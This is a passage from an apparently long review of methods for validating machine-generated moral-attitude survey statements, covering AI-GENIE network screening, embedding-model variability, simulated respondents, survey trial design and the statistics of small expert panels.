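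The software then builds a network in which weighted links connect related statements. There are two methods for deciding which links to keep. The graphical lasso keeps a link only if two statements are still related after allowing for all the others. TMFG (triangulated maximally filtered graph) adds statements one at a time and keeps a small number of strong links. Suppose the network for the five statements has these links:

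- A–B: 0.50
- A–E and C–D: 0.15 each
- B–E, C–E and D–E: 0.10 each

Exploratory graph analysis (EGA) looks for groups in this network. It simulates random walks along the links and groups statements that the walks often move between. Here A, B and E would probably form one group, and C and D another.

To compare these groups with the intended subscales, the software calculates their normalized mutual information (NMI):

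NMI = 2*I* / (*H*₁ + *H*₂)

*H*₁ and *H*₂ measure the uncertainty about which group a statement belongs to under each of the two groupings. *I* measures how much knowing one grouping reduces the uncertainty about the other. The NMI is 1 when the groupings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. If E were grouped with C and D, the NMI would fall from 1 to 0.43.

Next comes unique variable analysis, which removes near-duplicates. Two statements with almost the same meaning are strongly linked to each other and have similar links to everything else. The software measures this as

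overlap = (*s* + *w*) / (*m* + 1 − *w*).

Here *w* is the weight of the link between the two statements, and *m* is the smaller of the two statements' total link weights. To get *s*, the software takes each other statement linked to both, multiplies the weights of its two links, and adds up the products. For A and B, *w* is 0.50, *s* is 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015, and *m* is 0.60. Their overlap is therefore 0.515 / 1.10, or about 0.47, which is well above the limit of 0.20, and no other pair comes close to it.

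Of the two statements, the software keeps the one that overlaps less with the rest of the pool. A's overlaps with C, D and E add up to 0.18 and B's to 0.15, so the software keeps B. An expert would have kept A, because B doesn't specify an innocent victim, which is the same flaw the humiliation statement has. The rule finds duplicates well but doesn't assess which version is better.

The limit of 0.20 came partly from trial and error. Simulations with human answers had supported 0.25, but at that level the software missed items with almost identical wording.

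In the last stage, the software removes unstable items. It rebuilds the network 100 times from resampled data and counts how often each item falls into its usual group. With A gone, E has equally strong links to B, C and D. It might join B in 60 of the networks and C and D in the other 40, which would give it a stability of 0.60. The minimum is 0.75, so the software would remove E.

This result is sensible, since a respondent could agree with E either because she accepts harm for a greater good or because she favours redistribution. Kahane and colleagues dropped an OUS candidate that mixed harm with impartiality in a similar way. But stability here differs from stability in a survey, where researchers resample the data to learn whether a grouping depends on which people happened to answer. AI-GENIE resamples the numbers in the vectors, so its result provides no evidence about how people would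 answer.

Both removal stages repeat until every remaining item passes. In the example, B, C and D are left.

### How well the method does in simulations

Russell-Lasalandra and her co-authors tested AI-GENIE on the Big five, the most widely used set of personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each trait had four aspects, such as "anxious" and "insecure" for neuroticism. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, wrote 7,500 pools of about 60 items each, and the researchers checked whether the software sorted each pool into the four intended aspects.

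Screening raised average NMI in every condition, by 9 to 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100, depending on the model and how much randomness its settings allowed. GPT-4o at its default setting rose from 83 to 94. Llama 3 at its most random setting had the largest gain but reached only 71, so screening could not fully make up for a poor pool of statements.

Russell-Lasalandra and Golino (2026), in *Prompt Engineering for Scale Development in Generative Psychometrics*, repeated the exercise with newer models and six kinds of prompt. With a basic prompt, the software removed an average of 36 near-duplicates from each pool that GPT-5.1 wrote, more than half of the items. When the prompt also listed the model's earlier items and told it not to repeat them, the software removed only about 2. The final NMI was then about 98, and 56 or 57 items remained instead of 16 to 29. Adding examples, as the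 Greatest Good Benchmark did, made little difference to repetition unless the prompt also listed the earlier items.

That is useful for anyone extending a moral scale, but the NMI scores are harder to interpret. The generator writes an item for the label "anxious", and the software checks whether the item's vector is close to those of other items with that label. A high score means that items with the same label resemble one another, which they would also do if the generator consistently wrote about the wrong concept. For example, statements meant to be about impartial beneficence could still form a neat and stable group if they were all about everyday kindness.

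Russell-Lasalandra and colleagues claim only to check a scale's internal structure, and they write that content validity still requires experts. They also gave five of the generated personality scales to nearly 5,000 Americans, whose answers mostly fell into the intended groups.

### Predicting people's answers from the wording

General embedding models learn from ordinary text, but people can answer two statements differently even when the statements are close in meaning. Hommel and Arslan (2025), in *Language Models Accurately Infer Correlations Between Psychological Items and Scales*, therefore built SurveyBot3000 specifically to predict how answers to survey items correlate. *Can AI Understand Human Personality?* (2024) describes it as a fine-tuned version of an existing sentence-embedding model.

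The team tested it on new items and compared its predictions with people's answers. Its accuracy was 0.59 for correlations between single items, where 1 would be a perfect match, and 0.84 for both the reliability of scales and the correlations between them. The higher accuracy for scales is expected because scales average over items.

Screening, however, requires decisions about single items. SurveyBot3000's predictions of item correlations were off by 0.17 on average, and by more for mid-range correlations. An error of that size could make two of the weaker OUS items, which correlate at about 0.21, look almost unrelated (0.04) or quite closely related (0.38). Such predictions could help a researcher find the most promising hundred statements in a pool of thousands, but they are too rough to determine which of two similar statements is better.

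Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, studied material closer to moral positions. They collected people's responses to attitude statements on a wide range of subjects and found that GPT-4o could reproduce the correlations between the responses. It could also predict a person's attitudes from her other attitudes, even when the statements were not obviously similar. This makes it more plausible that a model could predict which moral views go together, including combinations not apparent from the wording.

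Such predictions are still limited because a correlation depends on who answers. The two OUS subscales were almost unrelated among the general public but strongly correlated among moral philosophers. A prediction from wording alone is the same for both groups, so it must be badly wrong for at least one of them. Language models, which were the respondents in the Greatest Good Benchmark, may have a third pattern. Telling the predicting model who will answer might help, but a researcher would need real answers from that group to find out.

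### The same items through five embedding models

In *What Reaches Expert Review?*, Brooks (2026) measured how much the choices made in automated screening affect which items survive. Two open-weight models wrote 32,000 Big Five items in 400 pools of 80, and Brooks screened every pool with five embedding models and both network methods. Because the items stayed the same, any difference in which ones survived came from the screening.

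When Brooks ranked all the pairs of items in a pool by similarity, the rankings from two embedding models were broadly similar, with average correlations between 0.73 and 0.87. The sets of items kept with each model matched much less closely. Under TMFG, only 41 to 57 percent of the items kept with at least one of two embedding models were kept with both. The graphical lasso removed fewer items, and the overlap rose to between 67 and 76 percent.

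Screening sometimes removed every item on a topic. Each pool began with 20 items for each of four aspects of a trait. With TMFG and the embedding model BGE-M3, screening removed all 20 items for an aspect in 119 of 1,596 cases. With the largest embedding model in the study, this happened in 27 of 1,600. Summary scores can hide such losses because the remaining items may match their labels better than the full pool did. For example, a pool of moral statements could lose every statement about killing while its NMI rose.

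Brooks also added a stage that turned the remaining items into 40-item forms for experts to review, with two items for each of the 20 aspects. This stage ranked items by how much closer their vectors were to a description of their own aspect than to that of the nearest other aspect. Forms built from items kept by either network method shared a median of 29 of their 40 items with forms built from items kept by both. When only the embedding model changed, the forms shared a median of 6 items.

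Both kinds of form covered all 20 aspects, so an expert who received one could not tell that a different embedding model would have produced an almost entirely different list. If the experts approve most of what they see, the choice of embedding model affects the scale's wording more than their review does.

### What defenders of automation can reply

The figure of 6 out of 40 is not very alarming, because it is well above what chance would produce. Each aspect had about 400 candidates for two places. If all the wordings were different and the software had picked at random, two forms would have shared 20 × 2 × 2 / 400 = 0.2 items on average. The embedding models agreed fairly well about the overall ranking of the candidates, and most of the disagreement was near the cutoff, where a tiny difference in score determines which items are selected. Two forms can differ in most of their items and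 both be good. No experts or respondents took part in Brooks's study, so it doesn't show that any of the forms was bad. The ranking stage was also Brooks's addition to AI-GENIE.

Defenders can add that human panels are not obviously more consistent, since three other experts might have kept different statements for the benchmark. AI-GENIE gives the same result every time for the same pool and embedding model, and anyone can rerun it with a different embedding model to see what changes.

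These replies are convincing if the candidates near the cutoff are roughly interchangeable. The OUS gives some reason to doubt that they are, since the survey removed more than half of the statements that philosophers had approved. When statements that look equally good behave so differently, it matters which ones get through. A sensible precaution would be to run several embedding models, favour the statements that pass with most of them, and show experts the borderline cases too. Brooks recommends keeping a record of what each stage removed, so that experts can see what is missing.

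Some supporters go further and see the absence of respondents as an advantage. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Music Generation Models with Generative Psychometrics* (2026) argues that AI-GENIE avoids the noise that fatigue, misinterpretation and the wish to make a good impression add to human answers. This is a fair point about fatigue, which has little to do with any particular statement. But if many people misread a statement, or if the OUS item about giving a kidney mostly measures fear of surgery, the item is at fault, and a method that uses only its intended meaning won't reveal the problem.

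Nearly all of this evidence concerns personality. Two exceptions concern attitudes toward AI, and neither involves moral theory. Russell-Lasalandra and her co-authors ran a small simulation on anxiety about AI, in which the lowest average NMI for any of the four topics rose from 70 to 88. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* describes a scale that began with AI-GENIE, though its developers then tested the items and removed more by hand.

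Moral statements are probably harder to screen by meaning than personality items. A typical personality item describes one habit or feeling, and a small change of wording seldom changes its subject. The meaning of a moral statement often depends on a single word or condition, such as "innocent", "necessary" or "if nothing else will save them". For example, "Harming one person to save several is right" and "Harming one person to save several is wrong" differ by only one word. If their vectors are similar, the duplicate filter could remove one of them. A long moral scale needs reversed statements, so a researcher should screen each direction separately.

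The case for using software to reduce the experts' work is therefore much stronger than the case for replacing them. *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence*, a review of the field, similarly concludes that these models can enlarge a pool of items but can't replace expert review or testing. Software is clearly useful for removing duplicates, and a filter that compares a theory's supporters with its opponents could remove many off-topic statements.

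The OUS could be used to test directly how much more AI-GENIE and SurveyBot3000 can do. A researcher could give them the wording of the 77 statements that passed expert review, without the survey answers, and count how many they remove of the 42 that failed in the survey.

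## The view that people's answers must decide which statements stay

Expert review and software checks both assess a statement by its wording. Psychometricians, who study how to measure attitudes and abilities, object that a questionnaire also depends on how people respond to that wording, and that a statement can look right to every reader and still fail when people answer it.

One statement in the extended set is about both manipulating and publicly humiliating someone. A respondent who would accept the manipulation but not the humiliation cannot answer it accurately. An expert may settle on one reading of the statement without noticing the other.

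Everyone may also give a statement the same answer. Suppose a researcher adds ten statements that everyone rates 7 to a five-statement scale. Someone who averaged 3 before now averages 5.7, and someone who averaged 5 now averages 6.3. The gap between them shrinks from 2 points to 0.7, and both look like committed utilitarians.

People may also answer a statement for reasons unrelated to the construct. If they rate the statement about giving away part of one's income according to what they have left at the end of the month, their ratings will correlate more strongly with their finances than with their answers to the OUS items on impartial beneficence. Checking this takes little time but requires survey data. Many of the cuts that reduced the OUS from 77 expert-approved statements to nine were based on answers from the public.

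### GPT-4's moral dilemmas and the people who judged them

People have judged moral material written by GPT-4, though it consisted of short dilemmas rather than statements. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, built a test called OffTheRails from 50 scenarios. Each has eight versions, which combine three features that earlier research had linked to moral judgment:

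- whether the harm is a means to the good outcome or a side effect of it
- whether the harm would have happened anyway
- whether the main character causes the harm or fails to stop someone else from causing it

In one scenario, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, which would improve its facilities but temporarily deprive residents of a well-loved space. In the version with inevitable harm, the city has ordered construction, so the residents would lose the space anyway. In the version about failing to act, a colleague renovates the park and Noor doesn't prevent it.

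The researchers wrote a template with blanks for the action, the harm, the benefit and the causes. GPT-4 filled in the blanks, and the team combined the pieces into the eight versions. This method gave the model much less freedom than few-shot prompting does, because people had already worked out the moral structure.

GPT-4 still could not reliably distinguish harm as a means from harm as a side effect when it wrote both versions in one reply, so the team split the work into two stages. In the first, GPT-4 wrote the means version and the side-effect version in separate requests, under human supervision. In the second, it wrote the other details without supervision.

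The split may not have fully fixed the problem. In the published means version of the park story, the renovation requires the closure, but the closure does nothing to improve the facilities. The work would go just as well if no resident had ever wanted to use the park. By contrast, pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley works only if the trolley hits him. Many philosophers would call the closure a side effect, however the story is worded.

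Eighty people then rated the harms and benefits in ten of the scenarios from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good). GPT-4 had written two versions of each scenario, one with a mild harm and a modest benefit to match, the other with a severe harm and a large benefit to match. As intended, people rated the severe harms worse than the mild ones, by 1.42 points, and the large benefits better than the modest ones, by 0.69 points. The difference for harms was about twice the difference for benefits, so the two versions can't both have been evenly balanced. The team used only the mild versions in the next experiment because earlier work had found that severe harm can mask other influences.

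In that experiment, 100 people each judged 16 of the 80 mild dilemmas. They rated whether the act was morally permissible and whether the main character intended the harm. The table gives the average differences in rating, with 95 percent credible intervals (ranges that probably contain the true differences, given the team's statistical model).

| Comparison | Permissibility | Intention |
|---|---|---|
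| Means minus side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
| Avoidable minus inevitable harm | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |
| Acting minus failing to act | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) |

Four of the six predicted differences appeared. People found harm less permissible and more intentional when it was a means to an end, and also when it was avoidable. Fränken and colleagues had also predicted that acting would seem worse than failing to act, but it did not. They describe the result as no credible effect, although the interval for permissibility lies entirely above zero. If anything, people judged acting slightly more permissible than failing to act.

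Even the effects that did appear were small. The team suggests that people made their own assumptions about the stories. In a standard trolley case nobody else can intervene, but a reader of the park story may assume that someone else would renovate the park if Noor didn't. The colleague's role also complicates the story, since few people expect an architect to block a coworker's project. A reviewer who checked only whether GPT-4 had filled in the template correctly could easily have missed both problems.

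Fränken and colleagues were testing a method, so they did not use people's answers to remove weak dilemmas. People judged only 80 of the 400 dilemmas, and each of those received only 20 sets of ratings. If ratings of a dilemma have a standard deviation of one point, the average of 20 ratings has a standard error of about 0.22 points, nearly as large as the biggest effect on permissibility. A trial this size can be used to test a type of dilemma, but it is too small to show which individual dilemmas should stay.

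### What happened when people answered generated scales

Trials of whole questionnaires have gone better. When 140 American undergraduates answered unedited GPT-4 Turbo scales for self-esteem and right-wing authoritarianism, their total scores correlated strongly with their scores on established scales. The generated scales also had higher internal consistency, measured by alpha, but the generated authoritarianism scale had 15 items and the established one had 10, and adding items raises alpha by itself. Scores on the three parts of the authoritarianism scale agreed less well with the established ones. The model may have drawn on memorized items, since one was almost identical to an item in two published scales.

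The prompt affects how well people's answers fit the intended structure. For *Prompt Engineering in Scale Development*, Paul (2025) had GPT-4 write scales for job satisfaction, commitment to an employer and fairness at work. One prompt gave only the names of the attitude and its parts, another added three example items, and a third gave definitions instead of examples. Paul used the first output unchanged. Eighty-three working adults rated how well each item matched its definition. Another 346 people answered the items, and Paul used the answers of 196 of them for the confirmatory factor analysis.

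The table compares the prompts with examples and with definitions. The judges' ratings are fractions of the maximum score.

| Attitude | Prompt | Judges' rating | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | Examples | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Job satisfaction | Definitions | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Commitment | Examples | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Commitment | Definitions | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.09 |
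| Fairness | Examples | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Fairness | Definitions | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.06 |

Definitions worked better than examples for all three attitudes, and few-shot prompting, the method used for the Greatest Good Benchmark, gave the weakest fit overall. Paul suspects that the model treats the examples' topics as the limits of the attitude. This is plausible, but Paul ran each prompt once per attitude and did not test examples and definitions together. Anyone extending an established scale can give the model both.

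The judges' ratings predicted people's answers poorly. The fairness items written from examples had the lowest rating of the six sets but fitted better than the other two sets written from examples. Paul applied a standard under which a rating below 0.84 means weak content, and five of the six sets would have failed it. These judges were not experts, and experts might have done better.

Reliability did not reveal the differences either. Omega, a reliability measure similar to alpha, was at least 0.92 for every generated scale, and total scores correlated between 0.78 and 0.90 with those on established scales, whatever the prompt. These figures do not show how badly the commitment items written from examples fitted their intended structure.

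Short scales are a harder test of generated items. Barends and de Vries (2024), in *Developing and Improving Personality Inventories Using Generative Artificial Intelligence*, asked ChatGPT for 24 items on the six HEXACO traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. All 682 respondents also answered a human-written scale of the same length and an established 60-item scale. This is a good design because the first allows a fair comparison and the second is a trusted reference.

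The generated scale did about as well as the human-written one. Among the 228 people who answered the first version, the average alpha was 0.51 for the generated scale and 0.53 for the human-written scale. The average correlation with the matching 60-item scores was 0.68 for the generated scale and 0.72 for the human-written scale. Alphas this low are normal when only four varied items cover a broad trait.

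Barends and de Vries then asked ChatGPT to rewrite the items, once to improve reliability and once to improve content, but neither request worked. In the version meant to improve content, alpha for emotionality was only 0.22, compared with 0.53 in the original. ChatGPT had also labelled an honesty-humility item as reverse-scored when it wasn't, and the researchers' manual check missed this. Response data make such errors easy to find, because an item scored in the wrong direction correlates negatively with the others on its scale.

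ChatGPT can also write more elaborate items. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Item Generation for Personality Situational Judgment Tests with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write 40 situations in Chinese, each with four possible reactions, to measure five narrow traits. They gave the unedited test to 443 people. Two indices of model fit were good (CFI 0.95, RMSEA 0.03), but a third, the SRMR, was 0.11, above the usual limit of 0.08. Alpha ranged from 0.57 to 0.84. When 80 people retook the test two weeks later, the correlations between their two scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.77.

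The results were weakest for compliance, the tendency to give way in a conflict. The new compliance score correlated at only 0.36 with an established measure of compliance, but at 0.39 with established measures of gregariousness and of openness to ideas. Li and colleagues describe a related trial in which a GPT-3.5 test of gregariousness fitted poorly with 11 situations but acceptably after researchers cut it to eight.

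A questionnaire can even predict real outcomes without measuring the traits named in its labels. Rotem Monsa and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem had GPT-4 write one personality questionnaire from the DSM-5, the standard diagnostic manual in psychiatry, and another from an astrology textbook. The Jerusalem Post gives the title of their 2026 paper as *Generating and analyzing personality questionnaires using large language models*. Six hundred people answered both questionnaires and a standard Big Five questionnaire. According to Therapy Toronto's *ChatGPT can generate personality tests and predict people's responses*, traits from the manual that usually go together also did so in the answers, but traits that the textbook assigns to the same group of star signs did not.

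But both questionnaires predicted depression, anxiety and well-being about as well as the Big Five questionnaire did. The astrology items evidently described real features of people, but not the ones astrologers believe in. Similarly, a set of moral statements could predict donations while measuring a mixture of kindness, guilt and religious duty. A trial therefore has to test how statements group together as well as what they predict.

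### How far this carries over to moral statements

The trials suggest that GPT-4's unedited items were often about as good as items in finished human-written scales, even though the human items had usually survived several rounds of selection. Newer models may well do better. But there are reasons to expect more trouble with moral statements.

People responding to a personality item describe themselves, a subject they know something about, but those responding to a moral statement often have to judge an imaginary case and accept its facts. If a respondent doubts that a painful experiment could guarantee a new painkiller, she is no longer answering the intended question. The park story had the same problem.

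Limited evidence also suggests that models do worse on traits close to morality. ChatGPT's first HEXACO scale matched the 60-item measure significantly less well than the human-written scale did on only one trait, honesty-humility, which covers fairness and greed. Li and colleagues cite another study in which honesty-humility and agreeableness items were weaker than items on extraversion and conscientiousness.

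But people find these traits hard to measure too. The established compliance scale had an alpha of only 0.58 in the Chinese sample, and low reliability limits how highly scores can correlate with anything else. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For compliance this gives 0.36 / √(0.57 × 0.58), or about 0.63. It gives 0.62 for openness to ideas and 0.60 for self-discipline, so compliance is no longer the weakest trait, though it is still well below gregariousness (0.78) and self-consciousness (0.93).

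The OUS survey is still the best guide to the likely failure rate. People wrote its statements, and more than half of those statements failed. There is no evidence that GPT-4's statements would do better.

### Letting models answer instead of people

Surveys cost money and take time, so some researchers propose that language models answer the questions in people's place. This goes further than AI-GENIE, which analyses only the wording. De Winter, Driessen and Dodou, in *The use of ChatGPT for personality research* (2024), had ChatGPT answer personality questionnaires in the roles of thousands of invented people. They thought the approach promising for trying out questionnaires, but the correlations between traits changed with the set of characters, and one set came from films. Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 similar roles, and the models' answers did not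 meet the usual standards for a psychological test.

More recent results are mixed. For *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to answer as British people of a given age, gender and, in most cases, ethnicity. They ran four studies, each comparing about 300 simulated respondents with about 300 real ones. The intended factor structure appeared in three of the studies. In one study, they used simulated answers to build a nine-item scale on shame, guilt and feeling like an impostor when using AI. Answers from 301 real people then fitted the scale's three factors well, with a CFI of 0.963.

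The simulated answers were much less accurate in other ways. In a study of how people see their own computer skills, the team matched each simulated respondent to a real one by age and gender. Simulated and real scores on the same skill correlated at only about 0.2 to 0.34, and simulated scores on one skill often correlated just as highly with real scores on another. These correlations seem to reflect the model's associations with age and gender, and little else.

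In the studies of existing scales, the simulated answers also had the wrong spread, even when the typical answer was about right. Cipriani and colleagues averaged each simulated person's answers over three prompts, which narrows the spread and may explain part of the error. But a simulation with the wrong spread cannot show whether real people would all answer a statement alike. The team recommends using simulated respondents only for early drafts.

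Models also tend to give answers that make them look virtuous, which is a problem when testing moral statements. *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* reports that GPT-4o reproduced some known differences between groups of people but scored high on a scale designed to detect answers that make the respondent look good. Simulated respondents with this tendency would probably reject harm and praise generosity whatever the exact wording, so their answers could hide the difference between a good statement and a bad one.

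Lim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators*, tried to simulate people who answer for reasons unrelated to the trait being measured. For example, an extravert would normally agree that she likes going to social events, but might not if she already had plenty of friends. The team gave each of 500 simulated respondents a trait, a short biography and a circumstance that might work against the trait. They kept the items whose answers still reflected the trait, then checked the selection against answers from about 77 people per survey.

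Their test closest to morality used Schwartz's ten basic values, which include benevolence and concern for all people. Among real people, randomly selected items had an average correlation of 0.26 with the values they were meant to measure. Items selected with the best simulation averaged 0.35, about half of the possible improvement, since the best available items reached 0.43. Just asking a model to rate the items gave 0.33. The version of the simulation that worked best for personality reached only 0.31 here, so a researcher who couldn't check with people might have chosen the wrong version.

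Items from the official questionnaire had a much higher correlation, 0.61, but the comparison is unfair because each official item was one of about four that made up the score. An item would have correlated with that score at about 0.5 even if it were uncorrelated with the other three.

The main objection to simulated respondents is that the test is circular when the same kind of model writes and answers the statements. Mistakes that the generator and the respondent share get through, as they do with the filter that Perez and colleagues used. If the generator wrongly treats equal sharing of food as part of impartial beneficence, a similar model playing an impartial altruist will probably agree that food should be shared equally, and the simulated answers will fit the intended structure very well. A model from another company may help, but it has learned from much of the same text.

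In *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026) compared 111 Italian students' answers to a GPT-written personality questionnaire with GPT's own simulated answers. Their answer to the title's question was "Maybe not yet". They point out that simulated answers must not only produce plausible scores but also vary and relate to one another as people's answers do.

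Defenders of simulation can point to the Hebrew University study, where ChatGPT predicted people's average answers and the correlations between questions with high accuracy before anyone had taken the questionnaires. That result isn't circular, because the predictions were compared with answers from 600 people. But it supports simulation only for questionnaires like the two in the study, so a researcher with new moral statements would have to repeat the check.

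The Greatest Good Benchmark is a special case because its intended respondents are language models, so their answers are real data rather than simulations of people's answers. But it tested only 15 models, and asking each one sixty times does not produce sixty independent respondents. It also compares models with the public, so its statements must work for both.

### What a minimal trial of the 90 statements would need

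A useful trial would be fairly small. A researcher can tell from ratings that a statement has failed, but often not why, so they should start by having about 15 people explain their answers aloud. This is the cheapest way to find misreadings, and it leaves time to correct them before the main survey.

Rules of thumb for survey size differ widely. Cipriani and colleagues cite guidelines of ten respondents per item, which means 900 people for 90 statements, or at least about 300 in total. Paul cites minimums of 150 for an exploratory factor analysis and 200 for a confirmatory one. A reasonable minimum is 300 people for the exploratory analysis and 200 new people to test its result.

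In a survey of 300 people, a statement whose true correlation with a scale is 0.30 will usually show a correlation between 0.19 and 0.40. With 900 people, the range narrows to 0.24–0.36. The smaller survey can therefore identify very weak statements but will leave many borderline ones undecided. The larger survey is worth paying for when every statement needs a firm decision.

The survey should mix the new statements (with the two duplicates replaced) with several others for comparison:

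- The nine OUS items, so that each new statement has an established score to match.
- About twenty of the statements on harm or helping that the OUS philosophers approved, including some that later failed. Like GPT-4's statements, these had passed experts but not yet a survey, so they make a fair human-written control group.
- Reversed versions of about ten new statements, to detect people who agree with everything.
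- The imaginary donation and a few trolley-style dilemmas from the original OUS research, to check that each subscale still predicts what it should.
- A question about personal finances, in case they explain the answers about giving.

This comes to about 130 ratings, or roughly twenty minutes per person. People can easily manage that many, since the Big Five survey by Lim and colleagues had 250 items. At Lim and colleagues' rate of £9 an hour, 500 people would cost about £1,500 plus the recruitment platform's fee.

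The researcher should set the rules for removing statements before looking at the answers. One rule could drop any statement that nearly everyone rates the same way, and another could drop any statement that correlates more with the wrong OUS subscale than with the right one. The minimum correlation with the right subscale should not be too high, because the OUS subscales are short and not very reliable. The OUS team accepted loadings as low as 0.30 in its exploratory analysis. If a subscale's reliability is 0.6, a statement with that loading will correlate with the subscale score at only about 0.30 × √0.6, or 0.23. When testing an OUS item, the researcher should leave it out of the subscale score so that it isn't partly correlated with itself.

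The 200 new people then answer only the remaining statements, and the researcher tests whether the two intended factors fit their answers, without removing any more statements.

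## What a small panel of experts can and cannot detect

Experts cannot recognise every statement that people will misread or answer for the wrong reasons, so a survey of 500 people is still needed. Research on ordinary survey questions suggests that they can recognise some. In Olson (2010), six experts rated questions from two surveys for which records showed the true answers. The experts disagreed widely, but the questions with worse average ratings had more missing and inaccurate answers.

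This is good evidence for expert screening, although it comes from the average of six people's judgments. The same test is impossible for moral statements because no records exist of how utilitarian a person is. *Evaluating Survey Questions* is less encouraging, because it reports that expert reviews, interviews and statistical methods ranked the same 15 items in quite different orders. The expert rankings largely matched those from one statistical method, while the interview rankings matched estimates of validity. An item that experts rate well can therefore do badly on another test.

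### One score for several questions

A researcher can ask an expert at least five things about a set of moral statements:

- **Relevance:** does this statement concern the construct?
- **Clarity:** will respondents understand it as intended?
- **Discrimination:** would a utilitarian and an opponent answer it differently?
- **Coverage:** does the whole set leave out part of the construct?
- **Missing items:** what statement would fill the gap?

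Health researchers already assess some of these qualities separately. *COSMIN methodology for evaluating the content validity of patient-reported outcome measures* (Terwee, Prinsen and colleagues, 2018) used a Delphi study, which surveys specialists repeatedly to find where they agree. *Measuring Violence Against Children*, a review that applies the COSMIN standard, assesses relevance, coverage and clarity separately. It defines clarity as whether the target population understands the items, which experts can only guess. In *Denture Hygiene Knowledge, Practices, and Stated Willingness to Use a Probiotic-Based Denture Cleanser*, four outside specialists rated every item separately for relevance, clarity and simplicity.

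Marraffini and colleagues describe only one score. The statement about sharing food equally is easy to read and roughly about helping others, but it separates utilitarians from their opponents poorly. Three experts who agreed on all of this might still give it a 5, a 4 and a 2 if the first cared most about wording, the second about topic and the third about discrimination. Three scores of 4 could also hide a real disagreement. Nor can the researcher tell from the score whether a statement is unclear and needs rewording or is irrelevant and needs to be removed.

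### How much three scores can show

The item-level content validity index (I-CVI) is the share of experts who rate an item as relevant. With three experts it can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. *Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?* (2007) suggests 0.78 as the minimum for panels of three or more, so all three experts on a panel of three have to rate an item as relevant for it to pass.

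Aiken's V uses the whole rating scale. For *n* experts,

V = Σ(rating − lowest) / (*n* × (categories − 1)).

This converts the average rating to a scale from 0 to 1. A common minimum is 0.70, according to the manual for *Package {contentValidity}*, software for calculating such indices.

The table covers three experts and five categories. The fourth column gives the chance that three people rating at random would reach the same V or higher. The last column gives a 95 percent confidence interval, calculated with the formula in the documentation for *aikenV*, another program. The ratings are illustrations, not the benchmark's scores.

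| Ratings | I-CVI, if 4 or 5 means relevant | V | Chance with random ratings | 95 percent interval for V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 16% | 0.47 to 0.91 |
| 4, 4, 5 | 1 | 0.83 | 8% | 0.55 to 0.95 |
| 4, 5, 5 | 1 | 0.92 | 3.2% | 0.65 to 0.99 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.8% | 0.76 to 1.00 |

Three experts with five choices each can produce 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations of ratings, and 10 of these have a V of at least 0.83, which gives the 8 percent. Only the last row's interval lies entirely above 0.70, so all three experts would have to give a statement full marks to show convincingly that it meets the usual standard.

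Suppose a statement passes if all three experts give it a 4 or 5. Random raters would pass 0.4³, or 6.4 percent, of statements, which is about 7 of 110. The benchmark kept 90, so its panel was clearly not rating at random, but ruling out random rating is a very weak test of a panel.

With eleven raters, high scores are much less likely to arise by chance. Random raters reach a V of 0.70, or 31 of the 44 possible points, only 3.5 percent of the time, which is below the 5 percent level. They reach 0.83 about once in 1,600 tries. If nine of the eleven must approve, the smallest number that meets the 0.78 minimum, random raters would pass fewer than one statement in 110.

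Real experts are more likely to rate leniently than at random. Suppose each expert gives a 4 or 5 to 70 percent of statements, regardless of the statements' quality. Three such experts would unanimously approve about 38 of 110 statements, and at least nine of eleven would approve about 34. The larger panel hardly helps because adding experts reduces random error but not shared leniency.

The average score of the statements the OUS panel kept corresponds to a V of 0.63, below the 0.70 standard. The average for those it dropped corresponds to 0.49, about what random rating would produce. The panel was therefore not lenient, but its philosophers were judging discrimination, which is a harder test for a statement than relevance. A fixed minimum for V makes little sense unless the researcher also considers what the experts had to judge.

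Averages over a whole scale can hide even more. *The content validity index* (2006) points out that researchers calculate the scale-level index in two ways, often without saying which they used. One is the average of the I-CVIs, and the other is the proportion of items that every expert approves.

In *Synthetic Content Validation of Pediatric Trust Instruments Using Persona-Driven Large Language Models* (Boone, Loban and colleagues, 2026), three people judged ten items about what builds a family's trust in a child's doctor. The average index was 0.80, which met the team's target, but the kappa for their agreement was only 0.20, not far above chance. Together, these figures imply that all three people approved four of the items and only two approved each of the other six. An index that counted only unanimously approved items would have been 0.40.

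### What a larger panel leaves unchanged

Experts who learned the same theory from the same books tend to make the same mistakes. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of *ρ*, a panel of *n* is worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.3, three experts are worth 1.9, eleven are worth 2.75, and a thousand are worth only 3.3.

The panel's composition therefore matters at least as much as its size. For example, a utilitarian may assume that opponents of utilitarianism would reject the statement about humiliating someone who threatens countless innocents. A deontologist could correct this mistake immediately because she accepts the statement herself, but ten more utilitarians might not catch it.

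Marraffini and colleagues describe their panel as experts in utilitarianism in one place and in moral philosophy in another, and their acknowledgments mention expertise in moral decision-making. The difference matters because someone who studies how people make moral decisions can better predict how a statement will be misread, while a moral philosopher is more likely to notice that it doesn't follow from the theory.

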